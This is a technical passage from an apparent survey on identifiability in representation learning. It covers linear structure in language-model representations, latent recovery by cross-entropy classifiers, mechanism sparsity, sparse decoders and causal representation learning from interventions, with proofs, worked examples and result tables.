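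They used the theorem to examine why researchers keep finding linear patterns in the representations of so many language models, even though different representations can give the same predictions. In one such pattern, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest".

Within the part of the space that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of those of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every text. Any model with the same probabilities therefore has the same parallel pair. Angles, however, can differ between models with the same probabilities. In the three-class example, the vectors from class 1 to classes 2 and 3 are perpendicular in the first model but 45 degrees apart in the second, so their cosine similarity changes from 0 to 0.71.

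Marconato and colleagues also study relational linearity. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q a question such as "What is the written language?" The property holds if the representation of the text followed by the question is a linear function of the representation of the text alone:

f(sq) = Cf(s) + c,

with the same C and c for every text. If another model has f′ = Af, then f′(sq) = ACA⁻¹f′(s) + Ac, so it has the property too, with a different matrix. The general theorem allows different dimensions and requires the relation to lie within the part of the space that affects predictions. Under that condition, either all models with the same probabilities have the property or none do.

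This explains how linear patterns could be shared, but not why any model has them. It also doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel vectors in plots of the full representation, including directions that could in principle be distorted without affecting predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm may favor certain representations. They also point out that a softmax gives every text a positive probability, while some texts never occur, so these models cannot fit the true distribution exactly.

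Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a version of relational linearity on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They asked each model about the language, tense, subjectivity or truth of thousands of sentences, and trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer probabilities from its representation of the sentence alone. The table gives F1 scores for how well the probe matched the model's most likely answer, using representations from a middle layer, where 1 is a perfect match.

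| Question | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language (20 options) | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Tense | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Subjectivity | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Truth | above 0.9 | about 0.9 |

Gemma-2's low score for subjectivity means little, because the model gave almost the same answer probabilities for every sentence. The difference on language doesn't contradict the all-or-none theorem either, since the two models don't have the same probabilities. The theorem applies to the last layer, where Valer and colleagues found a much closer match for tense in Llama-3.1 than in Gemma-2. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1 and 0.23 for Gemma-2. Their prompts also placed the question before the sentence, which differs from the original definition.

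### When a classifier recovers the true latents

Two classifiers can learn the same representation up to a linear transformation and still miss most of the factors that generated the data. In the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, for example, annotators might mark whether the robot stands to the left or right of the tree, with more mistakes when the two are close. A network with a one-dimensional representation and two classes satisfies the diversity condition. All perfectly trained networks then learn the same f(x) up to a constant factor, because f(x) is a multiple of the log odds of "right" against "left". But those log odds depend only on the gap between the robot and the tree, so f(x) contains no information about the ball.

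The result of Roeder and colleagues is thus a case of statistical identifiability, and Nelson and colleagues classify both it and the result of Marconato and colleagues this way. Structural identifiability also requires assumptions about how the data arose. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) supply these assumptions in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* for classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of the correct label.

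They assume that an injective decoder generates each image from a latent unit vector z in d dimensions. Each class c has a unit vector v_c, and its latents have a density proportional to exp(κv_c·z). This is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. A larger κ concentrates the latents around v_c. All classes are equally common, and the differences between their vectors span all d dimensions, which again requires at least d + 1 classes.

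By Bayes' rule, the log odds of class a against class b are then κ(v_a − v_b)·z. A classifier that minimizes the cross-entropy must match them:

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

This is the equation from the ratio argument, with the true process in place of the second model. Stacking d such equations shows that f(x) is an invertible linear function of z. The assumptions thus make the true class probabilities a softmax of inner products with the true latents, so the true process belongs to the same family as the model. If the classes instead had Gaussian latents with different variances, their log odds would contain squares of the latents, and this argument would fail.

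If training also forces f(x) and the class vectors to have length one, the matrix can only be a rotation or reflection. The axes are still undetermined, because rotating z and all the v_c together leaves every inner product v_c·z unchanged. The assumed process therefore has no preferred axes that a second step could recover.

The labels need not be meaningful, since Reizinger and colleagues prove the same result for DIET, which gives each training image its own label and trains a network to recognize altered copies of it. In simulations, however, class labels gave a higher R squared than per-image labels in all but one setting. With class labels, R squared was 0.998 for five latents, 100 classes and κ = 10. It fell to 0.82 with 20 latents, and to 0.66 with five latents and κ = 50. The theorem covers all these settings, so the lower scores reflect the limits of finite data and training. Replacing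 the von Mises-Fisher distribution with a normal one barely changed the score, while a Laplace distribution lowered it to 0.85.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to recognize the category of objects in artificial images, then used linear regression to predict other properties from the networks' 512-dimensional representations. For object size in the Shapes 3D dataset, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for regression on the raw pixels. For position in dSprites, the correlation was also 0.99, but raw pixels already gave 0.92.

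The theorem is unlikely to explain these results. The dSprites images show only three shapes, so the class probabilities can determine at most two dimensions of the representation. An object's shape also carries no information about its position. Position must have remained in the representation for some other reason, such as the network's architecture or the course of training.

The same problem affects their test on ImageNet photographs, where a linear classifier predicted most human-annotated properties, such as an object's pose, better than chance from a trained network. One of the two networks, a ResNet-50, has too few classes for its 2,048 dimensions. Some properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, were predictable even from an untrained network.

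## Sparse dependence as the second step (2021 to 2026)

A remote control that steers the robot changes the robot's position but not the tree's or the ball's. If a learned model mixes the three positions, the same command shifts several of its latents at once. Such a model can fit the images perfectly, but it has more arrows from commands to latents than the true model does. Lachapelle and colleagues based a new permutation step on this difference. It works for Gaussian latents when only their means change, a case where the iVAE's theorems leave a rotation undetermined. They call the principle mechanism sparsity. A latent's mechanism is the rule that gives its next distribution, and it is sparse if it depends on few other quantities. Volodin independently proposed a very similar method in 2021, but without a formal identifiability analysis.

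### The model and its masks

At each time step t, the current latents zᵗ generate an image xᵗ = f(zᵗ) + εᵗ. The latents at time t are independent of one another given the earlier latents and the actions taken so far, so one latent can influence another only with a delay. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* argues that this assumption is reasonable when the sampling rate is high, but notes that slow sampling can create dependence within a time step.

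Each latent has an exponential-family density whose natural parameter λᵢ depends on the past. Two tables of zeros and ones, called masks, list what λᵢ may depend on. Gᶻ has a 1 in row i and column j if the past of latent j enters λᵢ, and Gᵃ has a 1 in row i and column ℓ if action ℓ does. With the objects in the order tree, robot, ball, the scene has

Gᶻ = [1 0 0; 1 1 0; 1 1 1] and Gᵃ = [0; 1; 0].

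The tree's next position depends only on its current one. The robot's next position depends on its own position, on the tree, which it may hit, and on the command. The ball's depends on its own position, on the tree, which it can bounce off, and on the robot, which can kick it. Together the masks describe a graph with seven of the twelve possible edges. The model learns this graph during training, along with the decoder f and the function λ.

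### Relating the natural parameters

The linear step follows the iVAE proof, with the past latents and actions replacing the auxiliary variable u. Unlike u, the past latents are not observed, and the two models assign different latents to the same past images. The proof therefore compares λ at the true past latents with λ̂ at the corresponding learned ones. For Gaussian latents with variance one, sufficient variability means that the expected next latents do not all lie in one hyperplane, which is an ordinary plane when there are three latents.

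The noise level can also be unknown if there are more measurements than latents. If the two models had different noise variances, the noiseless observations of one would have the same distribution as those of the other plus extra Gaussian noise. That is impossible, because noiseless observations lie on a surface with as many dimensions as there are latents, and the extra noise would move them off that surface.

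The linear relation between T(z) and T(ẑ) is not enough to use sparsity, because the masks restrict λ, not the latents. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also prove the second condition in their definition of linear equivalence,

λ̂ = Lᵀλ + c.

Substituting the linear relation into the equation between the log densities shows that T(ẑ)·(Lᵀλ − λ̂) is the sum of a term that depends only on the past and a term that depends only on the present. Subtracting the same equation for another present value ẑ′ with the same past cancels the first term, so (T(ẑ) − T(ẑ′))·(Lᵀλ − λ̂) does not depend on the past. Since the differences T(ẑ) − T(ẑ′) span the whole space, Lᵀλ − λ̂ must be the same vector, −c, for every past.

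If we now change one action and hold everything else fixed, c cancels:

Δλ̂ = Lᵀ Δλ.

Each learned latent λ̂ⱼ is the sum of Lᵢⱼλᵢ over all true latents i, plus a constant. A learned latent that mixes several true ones is therefore generally affected by every action that affects any of them.

### Two actions and a rotation

The earlier Gaussian example with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2) shows the effect on the graph. We can describe its conditions with two switches, one that shifts z₁ by 1 and one that shifts z₂ by 2. The true graph Gᵃ then has two edges.

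The model rotated by 45 degrees fits equally well. In this model, the switch for z₁ shifts both latents by 0.71, and the switch for z₂ shifts them by −1.41 and 1.41, so the graph has four edges. The same is true of any other rotation that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees.

This result is consistent with the proof that no analysis of p(x | u) can remove the rotation, because the rotated model still fits perfectly and sparsity is a rule for choosing among perfect fits. Unlike the earlier theorems, which applied to every model that fits the data, this one applies only to those with no more edges than the true model.

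The choice also depends on how we describe the conditions. Suppose we treat the same data as a baseline and two separate interventions, with means (1, 0) and (1, 2). The true model now has three edges, because the first intervention moves one latent and the second moves both. If we rotate the axes until (1, 2) lies along one of them, the resulting model also has three edges, so counting edges can't separate the two models.

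### From fewer edges to a permutation

Lachapelle and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 5, applies to two linearly equivalent models with one statistic per latent. Its argument is easiest to follow for actions alone.

1. Suppose action ℓ affects latent i. The theorem assumes that the changes Δλ caused by this action span all the latents it affects. Some weighted sum of these changes then alters λᵢ alone, and multiplying it by Lᵀ gives row i of L. In the learned model, action ℓ can change only the latents to which it has an edge. It must therefore have an edge to every learned latent j with Lᵢⱼ ≠ 0.
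2. Since L is invertible, its determinant is not zero. The determinant is a sum with one term per permutation, and each term multiplies one entry from every row and column. At least one term is non-zero, so each true latent i has a partner σ(i) among the learned latents with Lᵢ,σ(i) ≠ 0. Every true edge from ℓ to i therefore has a counterpart from ℓ to σ(i), and the learned graph contains a relabelled copy of the true one.
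3. If the learned graph has no more edges than the true graph, it can contain nothing beyond this copy. The two graphs are equal up to relabelling.
4. Suppose L has another non-zero entry in row i, in the column of latent j's partner. Every action that affects i then has a learned edge to that partner. Because the graphs are equal, every action that affects i also affects j. To exclude this, the theorem assumes that for every latent there is a set of actions whose only common target is that latent.

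Step 4 assumes the graphical criterion. Each row of L then has a single non-zero entry, so L only reorders and rescales coordinates. After the linear step, the argument doesn't use the shape of the density, so it covers the Gaussian exception, T(z) = z.

### Three overlapping actions

The criterion does not require any action to target only one latent. Suppose that action 1 affects z₁ and z₂, action 2 affects z₁ and z₃, and action 3 affects z₂ and z₃. Then z₁ is the only common target of actions 1 and 2, z₂ is the only common target of actions 1 and 3, and z₃ is the only common target of actions 2 and 3. This graph has six edges and meets the criterion.

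It also shows why the effects of an action must vary. Suppose each action always moves its two targets by equal amounts. The following rotated latents fit just as well:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂ + 2z₃)/√6 and ẑ₃ = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)/√3.

Here action 1 moves only ẑ₁, action 2 moves ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and action 3 moves all three. The graph again has six edges, so the entangled model is as sparse as the true one.

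Now let an action with setting a move one of its targets by a and the other by a². At settings 1 and −1, action 1 moves z₁ and z₂ by (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which point in different directions. Setting −1 does not move ẑ₁, but it moves ẑ₂ by −0.82 and ẑ₃ by −1.15, so action 1 now needs edges to all three rotated latents. The same is true of the other two actions, so the rival has nine edges, while the true model has six.

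### Using the past instead of actions

Sparse dependence on the past can also identify the axes. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the expected next latents with respect to the current ones. For Gaussian latents with variance one, the chain rule gives

Ĵ = LᵀJL.

The matrix L now appears twice, so an edge from latent j to latent i produces learned edges from everything mixed into j to everything mixed into i. The rest of the argument is the same, except that the criterion can use parents and children in Gᶻ as well as the targets of actions. Here the theorem also requires T to be invertible, which excludes Gaussian latents with a fixed mean and a changing variance.

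In the scene, the tree's only parent is itself, and the ball's only child is itself. The robot's parents are the tree and itself, and its children are itself and the ball, so only the robot is in both sets. Dependence on the past is therefore enough to identify all three objects without any commands. More generally, the criterion holds whenever every latent depends on its own past and no two latents influence each other. Permutation-contrastive learning, by comparison, assumes that each latent depends only on its own past.

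Variability matters here too, because if two latents both shrink by 10% at every step, J is 0.9 times the identity matrix and every rotation leaves it unchanged. If each latent instead moves from z to z + 0.5 sin z on average, its derivative is 1 + 0.5 cos z, which differs between the two latents at most times. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the off-diagonal entries of Ĵ are half the difference between the two derivatives, so the rotated model needs all four edges.

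Lachapelle and colleagues check the condition on an example with a tree and a robot that has momentum. The robot moves by its last displacement plus the command, but stops at the tree if the tree is in its way. The derivatives during free motion, during a collision, and with respect to the position two steps back together span all three edges of the graph. Without momentum, there would be only two different derivative matrices for three edges, so the condition would fail.

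### Simulations

To apply the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that randomly includes each possible edge with a learned probability, and penalized the expected number of edges. They tested it on four artificial datasets, each with a million examples, 10 latents, 20 observed dimensions and a random neural network as the decoder. In two datasets the latents depended only on the past, and in the other two only on ten actions. The past or the actions affected only the means of the latents. Each result came from five random seeds.

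Without the penalty, their method did about as well as the earlier methods, most of which went no further than linear equivalence. With a suitable penalty, its MCC was clearly higher than any of theirs on all four datasets. The network was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that sparsity produced the improvement.

In practice, the penalty strength cannot be chosen by comparing MCCs, because computing the MCC requires the true latents. The researchers instead used unsupervised disentanglement ranking, which chooses the strength at which different training runs agree best with each other. On one dataset, very strong penalties gave runs that agreed closely but had a poor MCC. Their graphs had fewer than ten edges, too few to meet the criterion with ten latents, so the researchers excluded such graphs.

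They also broke the assumptions one at a time, using linear mean functions, which lack variability, graphs that fail the criterion, and latents whose variances changed along with their means. The penalty still raised the MCC in every case but one, though by less than before. The exception was time data with a linear mean function, for which J is the same everywhere. On random graphs, the penalty stopped helping when each possible edge between different latents was present with probability 0.75.

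### When some latents stay mixed

Results improve even on graphs that fail the criterion because the proof uses the criterion only in its last step, and that step still rules out some mixing without it. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) derive the general rule in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. For actions, a true latent zᵢ can depend on the learned partner of zⱼ only if every action that affects zᵢ also affects zⱼ. They call this result partial disentanglement, which lies between linear and permutation equivalence.

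Suppose the command to the robot is the only source of information and the past plays no role. The command affects the robot but not the tree or the ball, so the robot's position depends on a single learned latent. The tree and the ball can remain mixed with each other. The rule alone would also let the tree and the ball depend on the robot's learned latent, but for Gaussian latents independence excludes this, because any such dependence would correlate them with the robot.

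Relying on the past alone can leave a different pair mixed, the robot and the ball. This happens if the robot follows the ball as well as kicking it, because the two then influence each other and have the same parents and the same children. The tree still separates from them. Adding a command that affects only the robot gives the robot its own latent.

This kind of result suits objects with several coordinates. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien point out that we typically can't identify the axes used to express an object's position, but can still separate the object from the others. The remaining map is a block permutation, in the terms of the first section.

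They tested the rule in simulations with ten latents, replacing the penalty with an upper limit on the number of edges. Besides MCC, they report two correlations from linear regression, R and R_con. R is the square root of the coefficient of determination, averaged over the latents. R_con is computed the same way, but the regression for each true latent uses only the learned latents that the rule allows. If R_con is close to R, the excluded latents add almost no information.

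| Data | Edge limit | MCC | R_con | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, graph 1 | No | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Past, graph 1 | Yes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past, graph 2 | No | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Past, graph 2 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Actions, graph 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Actions, graph 1 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Actions, graph 2 | No | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Actions, graph 2 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

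With the limit, R_con nearly equals R while MCC stays well below 1, so the latents mixed, but only where the rule allows it. These runs would look like partial failures if judged by MCC alone. But the researchers set the limit to the true number of edges, which nobody would know for real data.

### A proof that skips the linear step

So far the priors have belonged to an exponential family, which is what makes L a fixed matrix. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* drops this assumption and works directly with the map between the two models' latents. Let w be the inverse of v, so that z = w(ẑ) takes the learned latents to the true ones. If the two models fit the same data, their log densities satisfy

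log p̂(ẑ | past, a) = log p(w(ẑ) | past, a) + log |det Dw(ẑ)|,

where Dw is the Jacobian of w, and each model describes the past in its own latents. Differentiating once in the current latents and once in the actions removes the volume term, since it doesn't depend on a. This leaves

Ĥ = Dw(ẑ)ᵀ H.

The entry of H for latent i and action ℓ is the second derivative of the log density with respect to zᵢ and aₗ. It is zero if the action doesn't affect the latent. For a Gaussian with variance one, it is the derivative of the mean of zᵢ with respect to aₗ.

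This equation has the same form as Δλ̂ = LᵀΔλ, except that the Jacobian can change from point to point. If H varies enough and the learned graph has no more edges than the true one, Dw has the zeros predicted by the rule for partial disentanglement, up to one reordering that is the same at all points. When the graphical criterion holds, each row has only one nonzero entry. For discrete actions, the proof compares the first derivatives of the log density under different actions. For dependence on the past, it differentiates with respect to earlier latents, and the Jacobian appears on both sides of H, as L did on both sides of J.

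A proof can therefore identify individual latents without first showing that the map is linear. However, it identifies them only up to a componentwise transformation, whereas the exponential-family version with T(z) = z leaves only each latent's unit and zero point undetermined. The nonparametric theorems still require smooth densities that are positive everywhere, an injective decoder, and latents that are independent given the past.

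### Sparse decoders

The same idea applies to the decoder, if each latent influences only some of the measurements. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, define the structure of a decoder as the set of entries of its Jacobian that are non-zero for at least one value of the latents. The two decoders are related by f̂(ẑ) = f(w(ẑ)), so by the chain rule

Df̂(ẑ) = Df(z) Dw(ẑ).

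A map w that mixes latents therefore tends to make the learned decoder's Jacobian denser. This approach doesn't require actions, time series, labels or independent latents. It avoids the 1999 impossibility result by restricting the decoder.

Zheng and colleagues ask what remains identifiable when the structure is not rich enough to recover every latent. They compare two groups of measurements and divide the latents into those that influence both groups, only the first, or only the second. Under their conditions, a model with a sparse Jacobian keeps these three sets separate.

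For example, number skill and reading ability might influence a group of scores on arithmetic word problems, while reading ability and general knowledge influence a group of comprehension scores. The two groups share only reading ability, and each has one latent of its own, so all three latents are identifiable up to a componentwise transformation. If a fourth latent, calculation speed, influenced only the arithmetic scores, it could remain mixed with number skill but not with reading ability or general knowledge.

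With more groups, one can combine such comparisons. Three overlapping groups divide the latents into up to seven regions, as in a Venn diagram, and each region can be separated from the rest. If the structure is varied enough, the method recovers every latent individually.

Whether this helps with images depends on how the objects move. An entry in the structure is non-zero if the latent ever influences the pixel. If the tree, the robot and the ball can each appear anywhere in the picture, every pixel depends on each of their positions at some time. The structure is then completely dense, so comparing groups of pixels can't separate the objects, even though only one object covers a given pixel at any moment.

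### Sparsity in other coordinates

All these results assume that the true latents are the ones in which dependence is sparse, but the coordinates people care about may not have this property. Suppose a spring joins the robot and the ball, and each one's expected next position is 0.7 times its own position plus 0.2 times the other's. In these coordinates the graph has four edges. But the expected sum of the positions is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and their expected difference by 0.5, and neither influences the other. If both objects have the same noise variance, a model with the scaled sum and difference as its latents fits perfectly with only two edges. Training with a sparsity penalty would therefore select it over the model with the actual positions.

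*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* generalizes this example to any number of latents, with an action that affects only one of them. The rotated model can have a much sparser graph between latents, even though the action now affects all of them.

Decoders have the same problem. In the earlier example of two school tests, x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, so both abilities influence both tests. With Gaussian latents, the model

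x₁ = 2.24ẑ₁ and x₂ = 1.79ẑ₁ + 1.34ẑ₂

gives the same variances and the same covariance with three connections instead of four. It makes the arithmetic test a pure measure of one ability, which is false in the original model. Any theorem that recovers a decoder's structure by looking for the sparsest one has to exclude this case.

The variability condition in the mechanism sparsity theorems excludes the spring. The spring's transition function is linear, so J is constant and can't span the four dimensions that its four edges require. When the condition holds, the graph of every model that fits the data perfectly contains a copy of the true graph, so none can be sparser. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic transition functions are complex enough to satisfy the condition, because the real world has many complex interactions.

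A trained model allows a partial check of this conjecture. Since Ĵ = LᵀJL, the learned Jacobians span as many dimensions as the true ones, and under the theorem's assumptions this number equals the number of edges. The spring example would fail the check, because the learned Jacobian is always the same diagonal matrix, which spans one dimension, while the learned graph has two edges. But if the spring were nonlinear in a way that kept the sum and the difference independent of each other, the learned model could pass the check and still not have the positions as its latents. In that case, the data can't determine whether the natural variables are the positions or their sum and difference.

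If the true graph is dense and its mechanisms vary enough, the sparse model is uninformative rather than misleading, because the rule for partial disentanglement then allows all the latents to mix. Many real systems may look dense over a long recording, because almost any two objects interact at some point. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest extending the theory to sparsity that depends on the situation, since most objects interact only when they are close together.

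## Causally related latents and interventions (2022 to 2026)

So far, one latent could influence another only with a delay. But if a robot kicks a ball and we see only a photograph taken afterwards, cause and effect appear together and the two positions are dependent. Let z₁ be the robot's position and z₂ the ball's, with

z₁ = n₁ and z₂ = z₁ + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise variables with mean zero and variance one. A model with independent latents can still fit these photographs perfectly. Its latents are ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂ − z₁, which are simply n₁ and n₂, and its decoder adds them before drawing the ball. A method that looks for independent latents can therefore learn the ball's offset from the robot instead of its position.

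Causal representation learning replaces the assumption of independent latents with a structural causal model. Each latent is a function of its parents (its direct causes) and its own noise variable, and the arrows from parents to children form a graph without cycles. An intervention changes the equation of one latent and leaves the other equations and the decoder unchanged. A soft intervention changes how the latent depends on its parents. A perfect intervention removes this dependence but leaves the latent random, and a do-intervention sets the latent to a constant. Data collected without intervention are called observational.

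### A polynomial decoder leaves only an affine map

Restricting the decoder is one way to obtain linear equivalence. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that the true decoder is a polynomial of known degree. They prove that if a learned polynomial decoder of the same degree fits the data perfectly, its latents are an affine function of the true ones.

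The argument is simplest for one latent and degree two. The true model writes each measurement as a weighted sum of 1, z and z², and the learned model uses 1, ẑ and ẑ² instead. Because the theorem assumes that the true coefficient matrix has linearly independent columns, we can solve for z and z² separately, and both are polynomials of degree at most two in ẑ. If z had degree two, z² would have degree four, contradicting that bound, so z = aẑ + b. For several latents and degree p, comparing zᵢ with its p-th power gives the same result.

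The latents can have any distribution and any causal relations, as long as they fill some region of the latent space. The conditions on the decoder are much stricter. If the true decoder has degree two, the latent is positive and the learned decoder is allowed degree four, then ẑ = √z fits the data perfectly but isn't an affine function of z. There must also be at least as many measurements as polynomial terms, so ten latents and degree three require at least 286 measurements.

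### Gaussian latents behind a general decoder

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, restrict the latents instead. The decoder can be any smooth injective function, but the latents must be Gaussian with linear causal equations. At least one intervention must target each latent, though the targets can be unknown.

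As in the iVAE proof, we compare log densities on the same observation, so the decoder's volume term cancels. Since only one equation changes, most other terms cancel too. If a perfect intervention makes z₂ a standard Gaussian unrelated to z₁, the log density of the intervention data minus that of the observational data is

½(z₂ − z₁)² − ½z₂².

One square comes from the old equation for z₂ and the other from the new one. However many latents there are, intervening on one of them leaves at most two squares, plus a constant and, if the intervention shifts the mean, a linear term.

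Stacking such equations, as the iVAE proof does, often fails here. It requires one independent equation for each latent and one for each pair of latents linked by a non-zero entry in the inverse covariance matrix. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that repeated perfect interventions on the same latent give inverse covariance matrices that differ from one another in only one entry. Interventions on each latent therefore provide at most two independent equations, which is too few if there are more linked pairs than latents.

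Buchholz and colleagues use the shape of the squares instead. Their simplest proof uses two perfect interventions on the same known latent, with different variances. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the old square and leaves a multiple of zₖ² equal to a multiple of ẑₖ² plus a constant. As with the statistic z² earlier, ẑₖ must be a multiple of zₖ. This completes both steps at once but needs two interventions per latent.

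With one intervention per latent, the proof works through the learned latents in causal order. The first has no parents, so its equation makes ẑ₁² a quadratic function of the true latents. This function must be the square of a single linear function, which makes ẑ₁ linear. If it were z₁² + z₂², for example, ẑ₁ would equal plus or minus the radius on every circle around the origin, and by continuity its sign would be the same on all circles, but a Gaussian latent takes both signs. The next equation contains only ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and completing the square usually brings it into the same form. The argument continues down the causal order until every learned latent is linear in the true ones.

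Buchholz and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if the noise can have any distribution, or if there are two fewer interventions than latents. Do-interventions aren't enough for this linear step either, although they work well with polynomial decoders.

### Constants and boxes

Once the map is affine, a do-intervention can isolate the latent it targets. Suppose the intervention holds the robot at one position while the tree and the ball still vary. Ahuja and colleagues require one learned coordinate to be constant on these images. That coordinate is a weighted sum of the three positions plus a constant, so moving the ball would change it if the ball had a non-zero weight. The same applies to the tree, so only the robot can have a non-zero weight. The learner doesn't need to know which object the intervention fixed, or where. But the other latents must vary in every direction, because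 if the ball always stayed two meters from the tree, a weighted difference of their positions would also be constant.

A weaker kind of information concerns only the latents' ranges. Two latents have independent supports if the range of one doesn't depend on the value of the other, so their joint range is a rectangle. The robot and the ball could usually stay close together and still satisfy this, as long as every combination of positions sometimes occurs. Rotating the rectangle by 45 degrees breaks the condition, because when one new coordinate is at its maximum, the other can take only one value.

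Ahuja and colleagues recover each latent up to order, scale and shift from observational data alone if all pairs of latents have bounded, independent supports. Unlike linear ICA, this allows the latents to be statistically dependent. An imperfect intervention can also make supports independent. For example, if a robot influences where a ball is, an intervention can weaken that influence until the ball can appear anywhere. If the ball's range then doesn't depend on any other latent, one learned coordinate isolates a single latent, but the rest can remain mixed with each other.

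Their simulations used 200 measurements, six or ten latents, and decoders of degree two or three. The table gives the range of average scores over these settings. The first two columns show scores for observational data alone, and the last two show scores when one do-intervention per latent is added.

| Latents | R squared, linear step | MCC, box constraint | MCC, linear step | MCC, do-interventions |
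|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Causal, few arrows | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Causal, many arrows | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

As expected, the box constraint helped only with uniform latents, because the causal latents' ranges didn't form a box. The lowest R squared, 0.72, came from the setting with ten latents and polynomials of degree three. The theorem doesn't cover this setting because it has 286 polynomial terms but only 200 measurements.

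The image experiments used a renderer that draws balls, which is not a polynomial decoder. On images of two balls, one do-intervention per latent gave an MCC of only 0.33 to 0.43, while five per latent gave 0.77 to 0.88. This fits another of their theorems, under which latents can be approximately recovered with a general smooth decoder if each latent has enough do-interventions.

### The same scene before and after

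Paired observations contain more information than two separate datasets. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, consider images of a scene just before and just after an action shifts its latents by an unknown vector δ. The learner looks for an encoder whose output always changes by the same vector δ′ under that action. Writing v for the map from true to learned latents, this means that

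v(z + δ) = v(z) + δ′ for every z.

If the shifts span all directions and a further regularity condition holds, v must be affine. With a single latent and a shift of 1, for example, the curved function v(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz) also changes by exactly 1, and only the regularity condition excludes it.

For an affine map with matrix A, the equation becomes Aδ = δ′. If each action shifts one latent and the learner allows each δ′ only one non-zero entry, then every column of A has a single non-zero entry, so A only reorders and rescales the latents. If actions shift whole groups of latents, the groups separate but their members can stay mixed. When groups overlap, the latents they share can also be separated from the rest. For example, one action on the robot and the ball and another on the ball and the tree can isolate the ball, provided there are enough different shifts within each group.

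This approach makes almost no assumptions about how the latents are distributed, but it requires the rest of the scene to stay the same. It also uses only the immediate effect of an action, before the robot's new position can influence the ball.

### One intervention per latent

Squires and colleagues asked how many interventions are necessary without paired data when both the decoder and the causal equations are linear. Observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent determine the graph, the equations and the decoder, up to the latents' labels and scales. If one latent has no intervention, different models can produce the same data distributions.

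We can see this by giving the robot and the ball a linear decoder, in an example that Squires and colleagues use with different signs:

x₁ = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

Suppose the only intervention lowers the variance of z₁ from 1 to 1/4. The variances of the measurements fall from 20 and 13 to 8 and 6.25, and their covariance falls from 16 to 7. The rival with independent latents ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂ − z₁ has the decoder

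x₁ = 4ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂ and x₂ = 3ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂,

which gives the same six numbers. The data don't even show whether the robot influences the ball.

Now add a soft intervention that halves the robot's influence, so that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + n₂. For any number c, a rival can use ẑ₂ = z₂ − cz₁. Its equations are

ẑ₂ = (1 − c)z₁ + n₂ without the intervention, and ẑ₂ = (0.5 − c)z₁ + n₂ with it.

The independent rival, c = 1, now fails because the intervention would have to create a new arrow, which the model does not allow. So we learn that the robot influences the ball. But every other value of c still fits, so the learned "ball" can contain any multiple of the robot's position except −1.

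If the intervention is perfect, with z₂ = n₂, the second equation becomes ẑ₂ = −cz₁ + n₂. If the intervention must also be perfect in the learned model, c must be zero, and the ball's position is identified up to scale. But we can't confirm from the data that the intervention was perfect. In the soft case, the robot has no influence on ẑ₂ under the intervention in the rival model with c = 0.5. A researcher who wrongly assumed a perfect intervention would choose this model and learn z₂ − 0.5z₁.

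Changing only the ball's noise, say to z₂ = z₁ + 2n₂, would be less informative than halving the robot's influence, because the rival model with independent latents would fit the data again. Buchholz and colleagues show that if all interventions change only the noise, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

In larger graphs, soft interventions that do change the influence of the parents determine which latents are ancestors of which, but not the direct arrows between them. If the tree influences the robot and the robot influences the ball, redefining the latents can add or remove a direct arrow from the tree to the ball. Buchholz and colleagues use their linear step to extend the results for both perfect and soft interventions to Gaussian latents behind a general decoder. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers linear models with more latents than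 measurements. One perfect intervention per latent is still enough if the noise is non-Gaussian, but covariances alone no longer determine the model.

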